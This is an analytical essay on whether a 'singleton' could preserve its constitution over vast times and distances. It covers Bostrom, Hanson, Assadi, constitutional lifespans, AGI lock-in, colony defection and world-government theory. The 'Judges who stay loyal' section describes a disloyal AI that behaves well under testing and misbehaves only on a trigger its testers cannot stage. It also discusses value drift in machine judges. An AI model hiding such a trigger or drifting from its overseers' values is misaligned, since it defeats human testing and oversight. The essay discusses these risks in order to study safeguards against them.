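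Bostrom argues that a country which protected its eudaemonic citizens would fall behind countries that did not. The invented figures used earlier can be applied to two countries of equal size, in each of which the expansionist group holds 1 per cent. One country taxes the group down to 2 per cent growth and spends the revenue on pleasures that add nothing to later growth. The other lets the group expand. After 460 years the untaxed country is about twice as large, and after 920 years it is 99 times as large. Selection now acts between countries, and the country that taxes the group must eventually give up its policy or become irrelevant. It may give up much sooner, because a government that foresees this has a reason to cut its subsidies before any rival overtakes it. A singleton has no rivals, so it can be less productive than it might be without being overtaken.

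He also considers what would happen if nobody built a singleton and the competition ended in war. Eudaemonic agents would not necessarily lose, since the two types need not form opposing sides. Coalitions would bargain for members, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winners on favorable terms. If advanced minds could commit themselves permanently to an alliance, those agents would be safe. But the victorious alliance would be a kind of singleton, and the world would have reached it with far greater losses than by agreement.

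This argument covers a wide range of singletons because it requires only an authority that can change the conditions of success everywhere. It holds only if rivals can turn higher output into power over the countries they outgrow, and if eudaemonic policies make a country less competitive. If happy, curious people turned out to be the best workers, a country could protect them and still outcompete its rivals.

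### The race for space

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models a race for space with no common authority. Colonists send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up an economy there, and launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim on an empty place against seeds travelling at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

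Suppose a colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey. The colony then founds *N*/*A* new colonies on average. If each generation covers a distance *x* and takes a time *T*, the frontier advances at the highest speed *x*/*T* for which *N*/*A* is at least one. Competition drives *N*/*A* down to exactly one at that speed, because a colony at the front that expected two successors could give one up to launch earlier or aim farther, and its descendants would pull ahead. Hanson finds that the colonists would also spend enormous sums on tougher seeds. If only one seed in a trillion survives and the danger is the same along the whole route, seeds that are twice as tough survive one time in a million, so a colony would pay up to a million times as much for each.

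Colonists who spend resources on anything except speed fall behind, and after enough generations only racers remain at the front. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns through the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. If racers who fall behind keep their ancestors' preferences, they hurry after the front instead of settling down to build lasting civilisations.

A singleton could prevent the race only if it acted early enough. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says the crucial period comes when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. While the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, later and richer expeditions can overtake any colonists who defy the rules. Once growth at home slows, colonists who leave with equally good technology become increasingly hard to reach. The rule against unauthorised departures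 therefore has a second purpose. Even if colonists never came back to threaten Earth, it would keep them from starting a race that no later government could stop.

Hanson gives at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He adds that life on the frontier would be hard but that colonists could still find value and happiness in it. In his model, selection works only over many generations of short journeys. *Space races*, a paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that long-range colonisation would involve only a few generations, so competition might lead to different strategies.

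His later chapter also describes a more hopeful possibility. A colony can leave a tiny part of its wealth to settlers who want to stay, and its seeds will hardly fall behind in the race. Those settlers could develop the oasis, defend it with few resources, and repopulate the deserted region around it. Far behind the front, the universe would then contain whatever the settlers wanted. A seed already carries instructions for building a whole economy, so an instruction to stop racing one day and live well would take up very little extra room.

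### How minimal could such an order be?

Bostrom's requirement that a stable singleton prevent every internal challenge to its constitution is hard to reconcile with minimalism. To meet this requirement, he suggests separate tax codes for eudaemonic and other agents, perhaps with a ban on the most dangerous types. Most inhabitants might never notice these measures, since in the example only 1 per cent of the economy pays the tax and everyone else lives as before.

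The tax office would have a harder job, because applying two tax codes requires knowing which agents are eudaemonic. For uploads, that could mean checking how much of their thinking they hire out and whether what remains is conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. The singleton could instead tax fast growth of any kind, which would require property records but no inspection of minds. This would also penalise eudaemonic agents who did well, and an expansionist could avoid the tax by dividing its wealth among a thousand small copies of itself, so inspectors would have to track who had copied whom.

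Whether a minimalist singleton has to do any of this depends on its constitution. If the constitution gives every copy a vote, power passes to whoever copies fastest, so the singleton must regulate copying to survive in its original form. A dictatorship enforced by loyal machines might not have this problem. It could keep its basic rules forever while its subjects turned into mindless outsourcers who kept paying their taxes. It would then have protected its constitution but allowed the outcome that Bostrom wanted singletons to prevent. A minimalist singleton has to protect eudaemonic life only if its constitution requires it or if losing such life would endanger the constitution.

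### Could strong defences replace a singleton?

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2025) provides the most useful test of the claim that a singleton is necessary. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights over territory. Nearly everyone ended up farming, although nobody had chosen this for humanity.

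Assadi admits that countries today keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels. He attributes this freedom to two conditions, both of which could end if growth runs into physical limits. Incomes are far above subsistence, which leaves room for inefficient choices, and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate bad practices.

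He names three conditions that could each stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the product of three numbers:

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

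Assadi does not assign probabilities to the conditions. Someone who gave each an even chance would put the danger at no less than one in eight, before lowering the figure for the chance that humanity dies out first. To dismiss the danger, someone would have to be very confident that at least one of the conditions will hold.

A world government powerful enough to restrain competition would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Strong coordination would also be one if it were permanent and could deal with defectors, because his list includes alliances and moral codes. Assadi notes that secrecy and the difficulty of making binding promises hinder such coordination, while a convergence of values would make it easier. Only the defensive advantage offers a real alternative to a singleton. If a territory can hold out against much stronger neighbours, it can choose a less productive way of life and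 only be poorer as a result. The country that taxed its expansionists would still be a ninety-ninth of its rival's size after 920 years, but nobody could make it change its policy. The defensive advantage would also avoid the risk of global tyranny, which makes Assadi wary of promoting world government.

For this to work, defence must stay strong through every later change in technology. Assadi mentions the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, some of whom still live as hunter-gatherers. The sea protected the most isolated groups from farmers, but only until ships could reach them. The expansion of the universe might eventually provide better protection, since it will cut groups of galaxies off from one another in tens of billions of years. Competition within each group of galaxies could continue in the meantime.

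Hanson thinks distance will favour defenders much sooner, because an invader would use more resources on the journey than it could gain from even a moderately developed oasis. But he allows that long-range weapons might destroy an oasis that no one could capture, and a threat to do so could be enough to control how its inhabitants live. In a LessWrong post on threats to a galactic civilisation, Jordan Stone says that most of those he lists either spread by themselves or have unlimited range. Phil Torres argues in Nautilus that colonising the universe could raise the probability of human annihilation. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls his Hobbesian picture of space largely flawed. The dispute depends on weapons that nobody has built, so confidence on either side seems premature.

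Even perfect defences protect only what a group already has. *How to make the future better* points out that a country or company that seized unowned resources in the solar system could gain as much as a billion times the energy that sunlight delivers to Earth. It could then outgrow and dominate the others without military action. Eudaemonic groups therefore need a good share of space before others claim it all. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* adds that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, so later trade and gifts would still depend heavily on the original division. Strong defences would make that division permanent whether or not it was fair. Dividing space fairly might take a worldwide authority, at least for a while.

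The groups would also need patience. Assadi describes a strategy in which they compete as hard as anyone until they are safe, and only then live as they wish. He is unsure whether people would give up present consumption for benefits so far in the future. The groups would also have to keep their original values through a long period in which success went to those who thought only of winning.

A defended territory would still contain competitors. If some residents cared only about expansion and grew faster than the rest, defences against outsiders would not stop them from taking over. To prevent this, the territory would need taxes or bans that no resident could overturn, which is in effect a small singleton inside its borders. Strong defences could remove the need for one authority over everybody, but Bostrom's argument would still apply within each territory.

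## Keeping the constitution over long times and distances

A tax that restrains an expansionist group for 920 years needs officials who will keep collecting it for that long. Few institutions have lasted that long, and a singleton would have to last hundreds of millions of years to protect eudaemonic life for as long as Earth stays habitable. All its measures against rivals and competitors depend on someone still wanting to carry them out.

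### How long written constitutions last

*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) counts 792 constitutions of independent states from 1789 to 2006. Of these, 192 were still in force, and countries had replaced 518 and formally suspended 82. Their 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half of constitutions last more than nineteen years. A published abstract of the 2007 paper gives a mean lifespan of 17 years.

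A constitution's yearly risk of ending changes with its age. Elkins (2009), in *Are Constitutions like Marriage?*, reports that the risk climbs to about 27 in 1,000 at age fifteen and falls to 20 in 1,000 by age fifty, much like the risk of divorce among Norwegian couples. A constant risk would have to be about 5 per cent a year to produce a mean life of nineteen years, or about 3.6 per cent to produce a median of nineteen. The rates Elkins reports would end only about 40 per cent of constitutions within nineteen years, so the published figures do not fit together perfectly.

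Some constitutions last much longer than the typical one. The legal scholar Brian Christopher Jones found a mean life of 43 years for the 95 constitutions of Western Europe, the United States and Canada. Ginsburg and Melton counted 14 national constitutions out of about 900 that had lasted a hundred years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). If every constitution had a constant 5 per cent risk of ending each year, only about five would have lasted that long, even if all 900 had been adopted at least a century ago.

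None of this comes near what a long-lived singleton needs. For a constitution with a constant yearly risk *p* of ending to have an even chance of lasting a million years, (1 − *p*)^1,000,000 must equal one half, so *p* must be about 0.00007 per cent, or seven in ten million. Even the 2 per cent that Elkins gives for fifty-year-old constitutions is almost 30,000 times that.

The figures count documents, and a political order can outlast the document that describes it. The Dominican Republic adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 and remained authoritarian throughout, while Colombia changed regime several times under a single constitution. Still, most new constitutions differ considerably from the ones they replace. Elkins and colleagues compared 92 features of the texts and found a correlation of only 0.53 between a new constitution and its predecessor, compared with 0.98 for a text before and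 after a year of amendments.

Some researchers trace most constitutional replacements to a leader who wants more power than the constitution allows. Wars and other crises make breaking those limits more tempting. The temptation is weaker if other officials are likely to resist, and a leader who can easily amend the rules has less need to discard them. A singleton would have no foreign wars, but it could still have ambitious leaders.

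### Why governments have changed

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the fullest case that an institution could last for millions of years. They assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning machines that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They start with four reasons why governments have been unstable and argue that each could disappear.

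Foreigners may overturn a country's order by invading, or merely by setting an example. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years because it lost a war. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A singleton faces neither risk unless it meets aliens.

Leaders and citizens also grow old and die, and their successors want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But Anders Sandberg's analysis suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power for other reasons, but the successors of the few who die in office can change policy. Machines would not age, and medicine might stop humans from ageing.

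New technology can change values too. Farming brought people together in large groups and probably made them more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would end once people had invented every important technology. It could end earlier if one coalition became so dominant that no invention could give its opponents a chance.

The last cause is rebellion. Some rebellions succeed because soldiers or police join in or stand aside, and others because the rebels defeat forces that stayed loyal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think loyal machines would prevent the first kind and a large enough advantage in strength would prevent the second.

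This is a good reason not to treat past instability as proof that stability is impossible. But the argument applies much more strongly to some singletons than to others. A world government with human officials, for example, would not face invasion but would still have the other three problems.

### Storing the constitution

The people who write a legal text cannot anticipate every case, and after they die nobody can ask them what they meant. For example, nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a dilemma created by modern technology. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore suggest storing minds as well as texts. A singleton could keep an emulation of a human brain, or an AI that had discussed the constitution at length with the singleton's founders, and consult it in hard cases.

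Digital storage could preserve such a mind exactly. The simplest method is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and correct any that disagree with the majority. If each bit in a copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of flipping each year, and a machine repairs the copies annually, a file of a billion bits kept in eleven copies would acquire an average of about 0.5 errors over a million years. With fifteen copies, the average would be about 0.000006. The storage required grows in proportion to the number of copies, while the expected number of errors falls exponentially. Modern error-correcting codes can achieve the same reliability with less storage.

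A singleton can protect its calculations in a similar way, by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. The number of repetitions per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even an enormous calculation remains practical.

These methods assume that errors occur independently. A meteor that hits a computer destroys every bit in it at once, so the copies must be far apart, on different continents and eventually different planets. The claim about storage is the best-supported part of the argument, since engineers already use these techniques. It also applies to every form of singleton, because a parliament can store its founding documents as safely as a machine can.

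### Judges who stay loyal

A perfect record doesn't help if the officials ignore it. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an advanced AI has the goals its designers intend, which is called the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face a fairly easy version. Machines of human ability would be enough, and an institution with no competitors could use slow and expensive methods to check them. The machines' goals also wouldn't have to match the founders' wishes perfectly. A machine that enforced a weapons ban could misjudge some borderline cases without endangering anything, as long as it stopped every flagrant violation.

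A machine that starts out loyal may not stay loyal. Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but if the program learns, running it correctly will change the machine. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which new experiences can alter. If machine values work the same way, a machine judge that studied a million years of new cases might end up with different values from those it had when the founders approved it.

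As one remedy, the singleton could load fresh copies of the founding judge for an important decision and tell them only what they need to know about the case. Some would hear the evidence in a different order from others. If their verdicts depended on the order, and the judges agreed that it should not matter, that would be a sign that the process was unreliable.

Machines that need long experience, such as researchers, cannot start fresh every day. Less experienced copies could supervise them, approve each new design, and test them in simulated crises. Bostrom suggested a related idea, the "safety pact", in the 2004 paper. Before an upload modified itself, it would give a trusted copy the authority to reverse the change if the original would not have approved of the result.

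Testers cannot stage every situation, however. A disloyal machine might decide to misbehave only after seeing the factors of a certain huge number, which it could quickly check by multiplying them. If its testers could not find those factors, they could never stage the event. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose closer supervision whenever something unprecedented occurs, together with tools that read a machine's intentions directly. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay enough could develop machines it understood well. They also acknowledge that constantly resetting and interrogating minds might greatly harm them if they can suffer.

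If a dilemma continued to divide the judges, a cautious singleton could choose an option that was safe but not ideal, and stop its machines from reconsidering the question. It could go further and halt all technological progress, or all philosophical inquiry that might change anyone's values. This would make drift much less likely, but it is hardly compatible with minimalism, because a singleton that had to stop its subjects from discovering a troublesome argument would have a wider scope than most historical dictatorships.

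### What a majority vote can do

Another protection against drift is to ask many judges and follow the majority. Suppose eleven judges each decide wrongly 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another. A wrong verdict needs at least six mistaken judges, and the chance of that is

Σ C(11, *j*) × 0.1^*j* × 0.9^(11 − *j*), for *j* from 6 to 11,

where C(11, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* judges out of eleven. The total is about 0.03 per cent, which is more than three hundred times better than a single judge.

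If the singleton faced one decision a year that could destroy its constitution, a panel of eleven judges would make a fatal mistake about once every 3,400 years on average. Adding just twelve judges, for a total of twenty-three, would cut the yearly risk to about 0.00005 per cent, giving the constitution a better than even chance of lasting a million years.

All of this assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent. If some feature of the evidence misleads every judge in the same way in 1 per cent of cases, the majority is wrong at least 1 per cent of the time, even with a thousand judges. If the judges share all their mistakes, the court is wrong 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single judge.

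Copies of a single mind are likely to share many mistakes, so Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend giving the copies slightly different backgrounds, and they claim only that voting can remove drift that is effectively random. Voting might catch a judge who had an odd experience. But if the founders misunderstood something when they trained the original, every copy will inherit the misunderstanding and the vote will be unanimous. Judges with different origins would share fewer mistakes, but they would also disagree more often about what the constitution means.

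### Disasters, and how confident to be

A natural disaster could destroy even a loyal institution. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural events have about one chance in 10,000 per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, a human society with no better protection than ours would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years, even if its politics were perfect.

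Machines would be much harder to destroy. They do not catch diseases, and with nuclear power or stored energy they could survive the years of darkness that follow a large asteroid impact or volcanic eruption. Changes in the Sun will kill all complex life on Earth in one to two billion years, which leaves plenty of time to move elsewhere. An institution that has met the requirements for controlling weapons, rivals and departures should be able to manage human enemies. Aliens are the main exception because they might be stronger from the start, but in the models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, a first meeting is billions of years away.

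They consider the arguments about storage and outside threats solid, and the argument about loyal machines less certain. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but say they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a society could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, and they say the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent.

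These figures concern whether such a society is possible, not how long a typical singleton would last. An even chance that a design works perfectly is also different from a small yearly risk that eventually adds up to 50 per cent. If the design either works or fails within a few thousand years, a singleton that has survived for ten thousand will probably survive for millions more. But if the yearly risk is constant, a singleton that has survived that long is as likely to fail in the next year as it was in its first.

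Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim anybody will build such an institution. Perhaps almost nobody would create one they could not later change, or perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough reflection. They also think extreme stability might require little effort. A world with every important technology, very long lives and cheap, loyal AI might become stable without anyone planning it.

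### Fixing the rules but not the outcome

Lock-in is an event after which an important feature of the long-term future is settled with high probability. Human extinction is one example. Another is many independent groups of colonists leaving in different directions, if this makes a singleton permanently impossible.

A singleton could lock in particular values, such as reverence for one religion. It could also resist all changes except a few kinds that it endorses. For example, a world government could make it almost impossible to abolish elections but leave decisions about taxes, borders and schools to the voters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give democratic voting and moral reflection as examples of changes worth allowing. They think this limited kind of stability might be good, since some stability may be needed to stop bad values from becoming permanent.

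Fresh copies of the original judges could protect elections just as they could protect a religion. They would have to decide what counts as an election, which could be very difficult. If an upload made a million copies of itself the night before a vote, or a machine persuaded everyone to accept a new ruler, the judges would need to know whether the founders would have recognised the result. How hard the rules should be to amend is a separate problem, which democracies have long faced.

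In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a way to defeat such a constitution without violating it. He points out that people may one day choose the preferences of the AI systems they create, and perhaps those of their own children. Rulers could then raise a population that sincerely supported them. Elections would continue, but the same side would always win, and the rulers would not need surveillance because nobody would want to rebel.

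If somebody decided in advance what kind of people would live in a singleton, it could look like one of the most minimal possible, measured by scope, monitoring and reserve power. Its inhabitants might live under few laws, with no cameras and hardly any police, because all the control would have taken place when they were designed. To keep voting meaningful, a constitution would have to regulate who may design new voters, which would substantially widen its scope.

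### From possible to likely

MacAskill accepts the case that machines could enforce a constitution indefinitely. He compares reloading the original AI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But within a few years of its adoption, Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether it allowed a national bank. Likewise, perfectly preserving the opinions of a singleton's founders might not settle questions on which they disagreed from the start.

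He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in", because "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape. In the cases that worry him most, the people in power could change course at any time but never want to. He also sees no sharp boundary between lock-in and weaker kinds of lasting influence. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might later change completely, but the future could still depend heavily on which of them had won.

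Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly discuss what is feasible. MacAskill's larger departure from them is to argue that events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to shape the future permanently. He expects the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how uncertain that value is, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. These estimates rely heavily on forecasts about AI. In Forethought's shorter summary of the essay, he puts the chance that an "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely rapid progress in AI, will begin within ten years at more than one in three.

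His other evidence is that rulers throughout history have tried to make their values permanent. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade ordered by Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Such purges show that powerful people often want lock-in. Most past attempts to entrench a regime eventually failed, so whether powerful people would achieve lock-in depends on the technology.

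MacAskill thinks rulers could lock in their power without having all the technology for it at the start. A world government that can secure its power for ten years may use that time to find a way to keep it for another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose each period is twice as long as the last and the rulers have a 2 per cent chance of losing power in each. They would have a 71 per cent chance of surviving seventeen periods, which add up to 1.3 million years. If every period lasted only ten years, the same 2 per cent risk would give them an even chance of lasting about 340 years. The argument requires each period of security to lead to a longer one, and nobody has shown that it would.

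He also argues that lasting stability doesn't require a single dominant power. Two countries could build their armies and police from machines that are loyal to a treaty between them, provided each could inspect the other's machines. If permanent, such a treaty might itself be a singleton. Strong defences around star systems could also bring lasting stability. A reader of Forethought's summary asks in a comment whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would fight until natural selection resumed. The objection seems right unless defence were strong enough to prevent conquest.

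### Governing across space

On Earth, a government can send an order anywhere in a fraction of a second. The nearest star is more than four light years away, so a colony there would wait over eight years for a reply to a request for instructions. If a revolt began a thousand light years from the capital, the news would take a thousand years to arrive and a fleet would need at least another thousand to get there. Almost any revolt would succeed long before then, so the reserve power must already be in the colony, under the command of somebody who will use it correctly without orders.

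In a note to his 2004 paper, Bostrom calls this "at root a technical problem". His solution is to give every colonist a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require colonists to ensure that their offspring share the desire. Another could require stricter checks on new colonists as technology improves, so that the probability of defection "asymptotically approaches zero".

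Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman likewise think that stable values could survive across many galaxies, even if the colonies were too far apart to communicate. If two groups of colonists met after a long separation and had developed different methods, they could settle their differences by a procedure that both had preserved perfectly since before they parted.

A singleton of this kind can keep its constitution but can hardly change it. If a government at the centre of the galaxy held a referendum, the question would take about 50,000 years to reach the farthest colonies, and their votes would take as long to return. Colonies that amended the rules on their own in the meantime would drift apart. So the choice between locking in values and allowing endorsed change becomes harder with distance. For its colonies to remain both united and free to reconsider, a singleton would have to stay small enough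 for them to discuss changes without such long delays.

### Why approaching zero is not enough

A line of colonies can be certain to defect eventually even if the probability of defection approaches zero, as Bostrom requires. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that a colony in generation *k* defects if all its ancestors were loyal. The chance that the line stays loyal for ever is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)… If every *p*ₖ is below one, this product is above zero only if the sum *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + … is finite.

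If *p*ₖ, the risk of defection in generation *k*, is 0.01/*k*, it is 1 per cent in the first generation, half that in the second, and eventually close to zero. But the sum of the risks grows without limit, so the line will defect sooner or later. If *p*ₖ is 0.01/*k*², the sum is only about 0.016, and the line has a 98 per cent chance of never defecting.

For a single line of colonies, the difference is mostly theoretical. If the chance of defection in generation *k* is 0.01/*k*, the cumulative chance reaches one half only after about 10³⁰ generations, and no civilisation has that much time. The practical problem is branching. If every colony founds two more, generation *k* contains 2^*k* colonies, and each could defect.

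| Chance that a colony in generation *k* defects | One line of descent | Every colony founds two more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Even chance of a defection by generation 69 | More likely than not by generation 6 |
| 0.01/*k* | Even chance after about 10³⁰ generations | More likely than not by generation 8 |
| 0.01/*k*² | 98 per cent chance of no defection, ever | More likely than not by generation 12 |
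| 0.01/(*k*² × 2^*k*) | 99 per cent chance of no defection, ever | 98 per cent chance of no defection, ever |

If colonies branch, the checks must improve faster than the number of colonies grows. In the last row, a colony in the twentieth generation may have a risk of only about two in a hundred billion.

The number of colonies cannot keep doubling forever, because even at the speed of light the volume they can reach grows only with the cube of time. If the number of new colonies in generation *k* grows with *k*², a risk per colony that falls as 1/*k*⁴ would be enough to keep the sum of the risks finite. Within a galaxy the sum is finite anyway, because the number of stars is limited, so the practical question is whether it is small. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars. For an even chance that none of a hundred billion colonies defected when it was founded, each founding could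 carry a risk of no more than seven in a trillion. The colonies would then have to stay loyal, and for an even chance that none defected over the next million years, each could have a yearly risk of no more than seven in a billion billion.

These figures are based on the assumption that any defection is fatal, which is too strict. Loyal neighbours could suppress a rebel colony if they noticed it in time and were strong enough. The singleton only has to prevent a rebellion that spreads to new colonies faster than others can stop it. Rebels might have an advantage because they could skip checking their offspring and, as in Hanson's race, put all their resources into speed.

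Neighbouring colonies can help suppress a rebellion only if they do not share the flaw that caused it. If every colony descends from the same carefully tested design, defections may be extremely rare. But a flaw that the tests missed would be present everywhere, and the colonies that ought to suppress a rebellion might join it. Varied designs would make a general revolt less likely but small revolts more common. As with the eleven judges, a singleton would have to guess which kind of failure was more dangerous before seeing either.

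Bostrom's plan requires much less monitoring than filming everybody, because the singleton inspects new minds at creation and can then leave them alone. But the rule behind the inspections is very intrusive, since it forbids anyone in the galaxy to have a child who might reject the basic law. A singleton that found this unacceptable could avoid most of the problem by settling only a few nearby systems. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that this would be enough to survive the end of the Earth, and messages would take only a few years. With ten colonies instead of a hundred billion, ordinary supervision might be enough. But the singleton could then never drop its rule against unauthorised departures, because empty stars would always be within reach.

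## A democratic world government

Stored founding documents, loyal judges and checks on new colonies could preserve almost any kind of singleton. A democratic singleton has the extra problem of letting voters replace their rulers and change most laws while preventing anyone from using that freedom to end democracy. Philosophers have argued about world government for centuries, and *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) reports that the subject has returned to mainstream scholarship on international relations.

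### The parts of a world federation

Modern supporters of world government have mostly wanted a federation, in which the central government has a list of powers and the member states keep the rest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Einstein called in 1946 for a world government that would settle conflicts between nations by judicial decision. It would operate under a constitution the nations had approved and have sole control of offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, founded the following year, wanted to turn the United Nations into a federation with power over armaments.

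Proposals for a democratic world government differ in how much power they would give it. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, the American political scientist Wendt (2015) asks only for control over organised violence. Countries would keep control of education, taxation and culture, and Wendt says the result might be "quite minimalist". The philosopher Iris Marion Young wanted global regulation in seven fields, including trade, migration, the environment and welfare rights. David Held, a theorist of global democracy, wanted a guaranteed annual income for everyone on Earth. A country could keep its own welfare system under Wendt's plan but might have to change it under Young's or Held's.

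Federalists usually add the principle of subsidiarity, which leaves each decision to the smallest unit that can handle it. A town can run its own schools, for example, but it cannot control a virus that escapes from a laboratory in another country. *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* (2024) argues that local politics can be fundamentally important in any state that keeps order over a large territory, because people everywhere rely on local groups to get along with their neighbours. A world government would therefore probably have to work through local leaders, even if its constitution never mentioned them.

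Somebody must decide which questions belong to the federation and which to its member states. Suppose a country licenses laboratories that make DNA to order, and the federation claims that its power over weapons covers such licensing. A federal court would settle the dispute, and its judges would in effect set the limits of the government that pays them. The philosopher Thomas Pogge wants states to have ultimate authority in some areas and a world government, with its own means of enforcement, to have it in others. Such an order could still be a singleton, but the agency at the highest level would be whoever decides which areas belong to the states and which to the world government.

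Emergencies make that line harder to maintain. Wendt borrows the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that the sovereign is whoever decides what to do when the rules give no clear answer. Even a federation with one listed power would need somebody to decide who counts as an enemy, so its constitution should specify who may declare an emergency and how soon the declaration expires.

Einstein's plan would disarm the member states. Wendt would let them keep their armies, as the fifty American states keep police forces and National Guard units, but none could use force without the federation's permission. Whether Wendt's version is a singleton depends on how the armies compare. If a member with 30 per cent of the world's forces defied the federation, the other members, with 70 per cent, would outnumber it only if more than three sevenths of their forces fought. Disarming the members avoids this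 problem but leaves nobody outside the single army who could resist it.

### Kant's league and Rawls's agreement

Immanuel Kant objected that laws weaken as a government extends its range. He also feared "a soulless despotism" that would crush freedom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argues that reason favours a world republic. He says that states should give up their lawless freedom, as individuals do, and form a growing state of nations that would eventually include everyone. Since states refuse, he settles for a "negative surrogate", an alliance that prevents war and gradually attracts new members. This alliance would have neither of a singleton's powers. Its members would not submit to common laws or to compulsion, so Kant admits that their hostility could break out again at any time.

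Kant also saw a contradiction in the idea of a state made of states. A state has a superior who makes laws and an inferior who obeys them, so nations that joined one would stop being separate nations. This argument applies only partly to a federation with listed powers, because its members obey the federation on weapons but make their own laws on almost everything else.

Kant thought good government required more than voting. It had to be representative, with an executive separate from the legislature. He used "democracy" for a system in which everybody both makes the laws and carries them out, and called it a despotism because the majority then acts directly against whoever disagrees. A world parliament that also commanded the police would fail his test even if every adult on Earth had elected it.

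In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls followed Kant in thinking that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire, torn by civil strife as regions tried to win their freedom. But he was writing about a regime with the usual powers of a central government. His objection is weaker against a federation that controls only weapons, since its regions would already run most of their own affairs. Rawls would allow international organisations to impose sanctions, or even intervene by force, when a country gravely violated human rights.

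Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, notes that Kant rejected a world state partly because the technology of his day made one impossible. Orders now cross the planet in a fraction of a second, so distance alone no longer weakens the laws. But modern communications technology also helps a despot watch his subjects, which makes lasting despotism more likely even as anarchy becomes less likely. Despotism is the more serious danger for a singleton because nobody outside could end it.

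The civil strife Rawls described does not depend on distance. A reader commenting on *Singleton*, an essay about the risks and benefits of one world government, points out that wars between states would probably become conflicts between groups inside one state, and that existing governments have not solved secession, terrorism or ethnic violence. A singleton could let a region make its own laws, and perhaps call itself independent, but could not let it leave with an army that might one day match the singleton's. The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr feared that a world government without enough social cohesion would have to rule by authoritarian means.

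Koenig-Archibugi argues in *The controversial case for a world government* that a world government need not bring tyranny and may be more plausible and desirable than people think. Korab-Karpowicz (2018) takes the opposite side in *Why a World State Is Unnecessary*. Neither can cite an example, since no government has ever ruled the world.

### Would a world state arise anyway?

In a 2003 article, Wendt argues that rivalry between states will eventually bring about its own end. States without a common government compete in arms, which makes weapons more destructive and war between equals harder to bear. Individuals and groups also struggle for recognition, wanting others to accept their identity and standing. Wendt takes this idea from the philosopher Hegel, who thought such struggles turn individuals into a community with a state. Hegel did not extend this conclusion to relations between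 states, but Wendt does, arguing that modern weapons have made states too vulnerable to remain self-sufficient.

He describes five stages: a system of states, a society of states, a world society, collective security and a world state. Each responds to an instability in the one before. He guesses the last will arrive within 100 to 200 years, though he says the theory does not depend on the date.

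In his 2015 talk, Wendt adds a moral argument for the final step. Even peaceful democracies claim the right to decide alone which foreigners are enemies and may be killed. Democracy requires those in power to answer to the people they affect, and the Iraqis who died after the 2003 invasion had no say in the American decision. He thinks this contradiction will keep a world of separate democracies unstable. This prediction is hard to accept, because countries have lived with equally plain contradictions for centuries. The United States, for example, declared all men equal almost ninety years before it abolished slavery.

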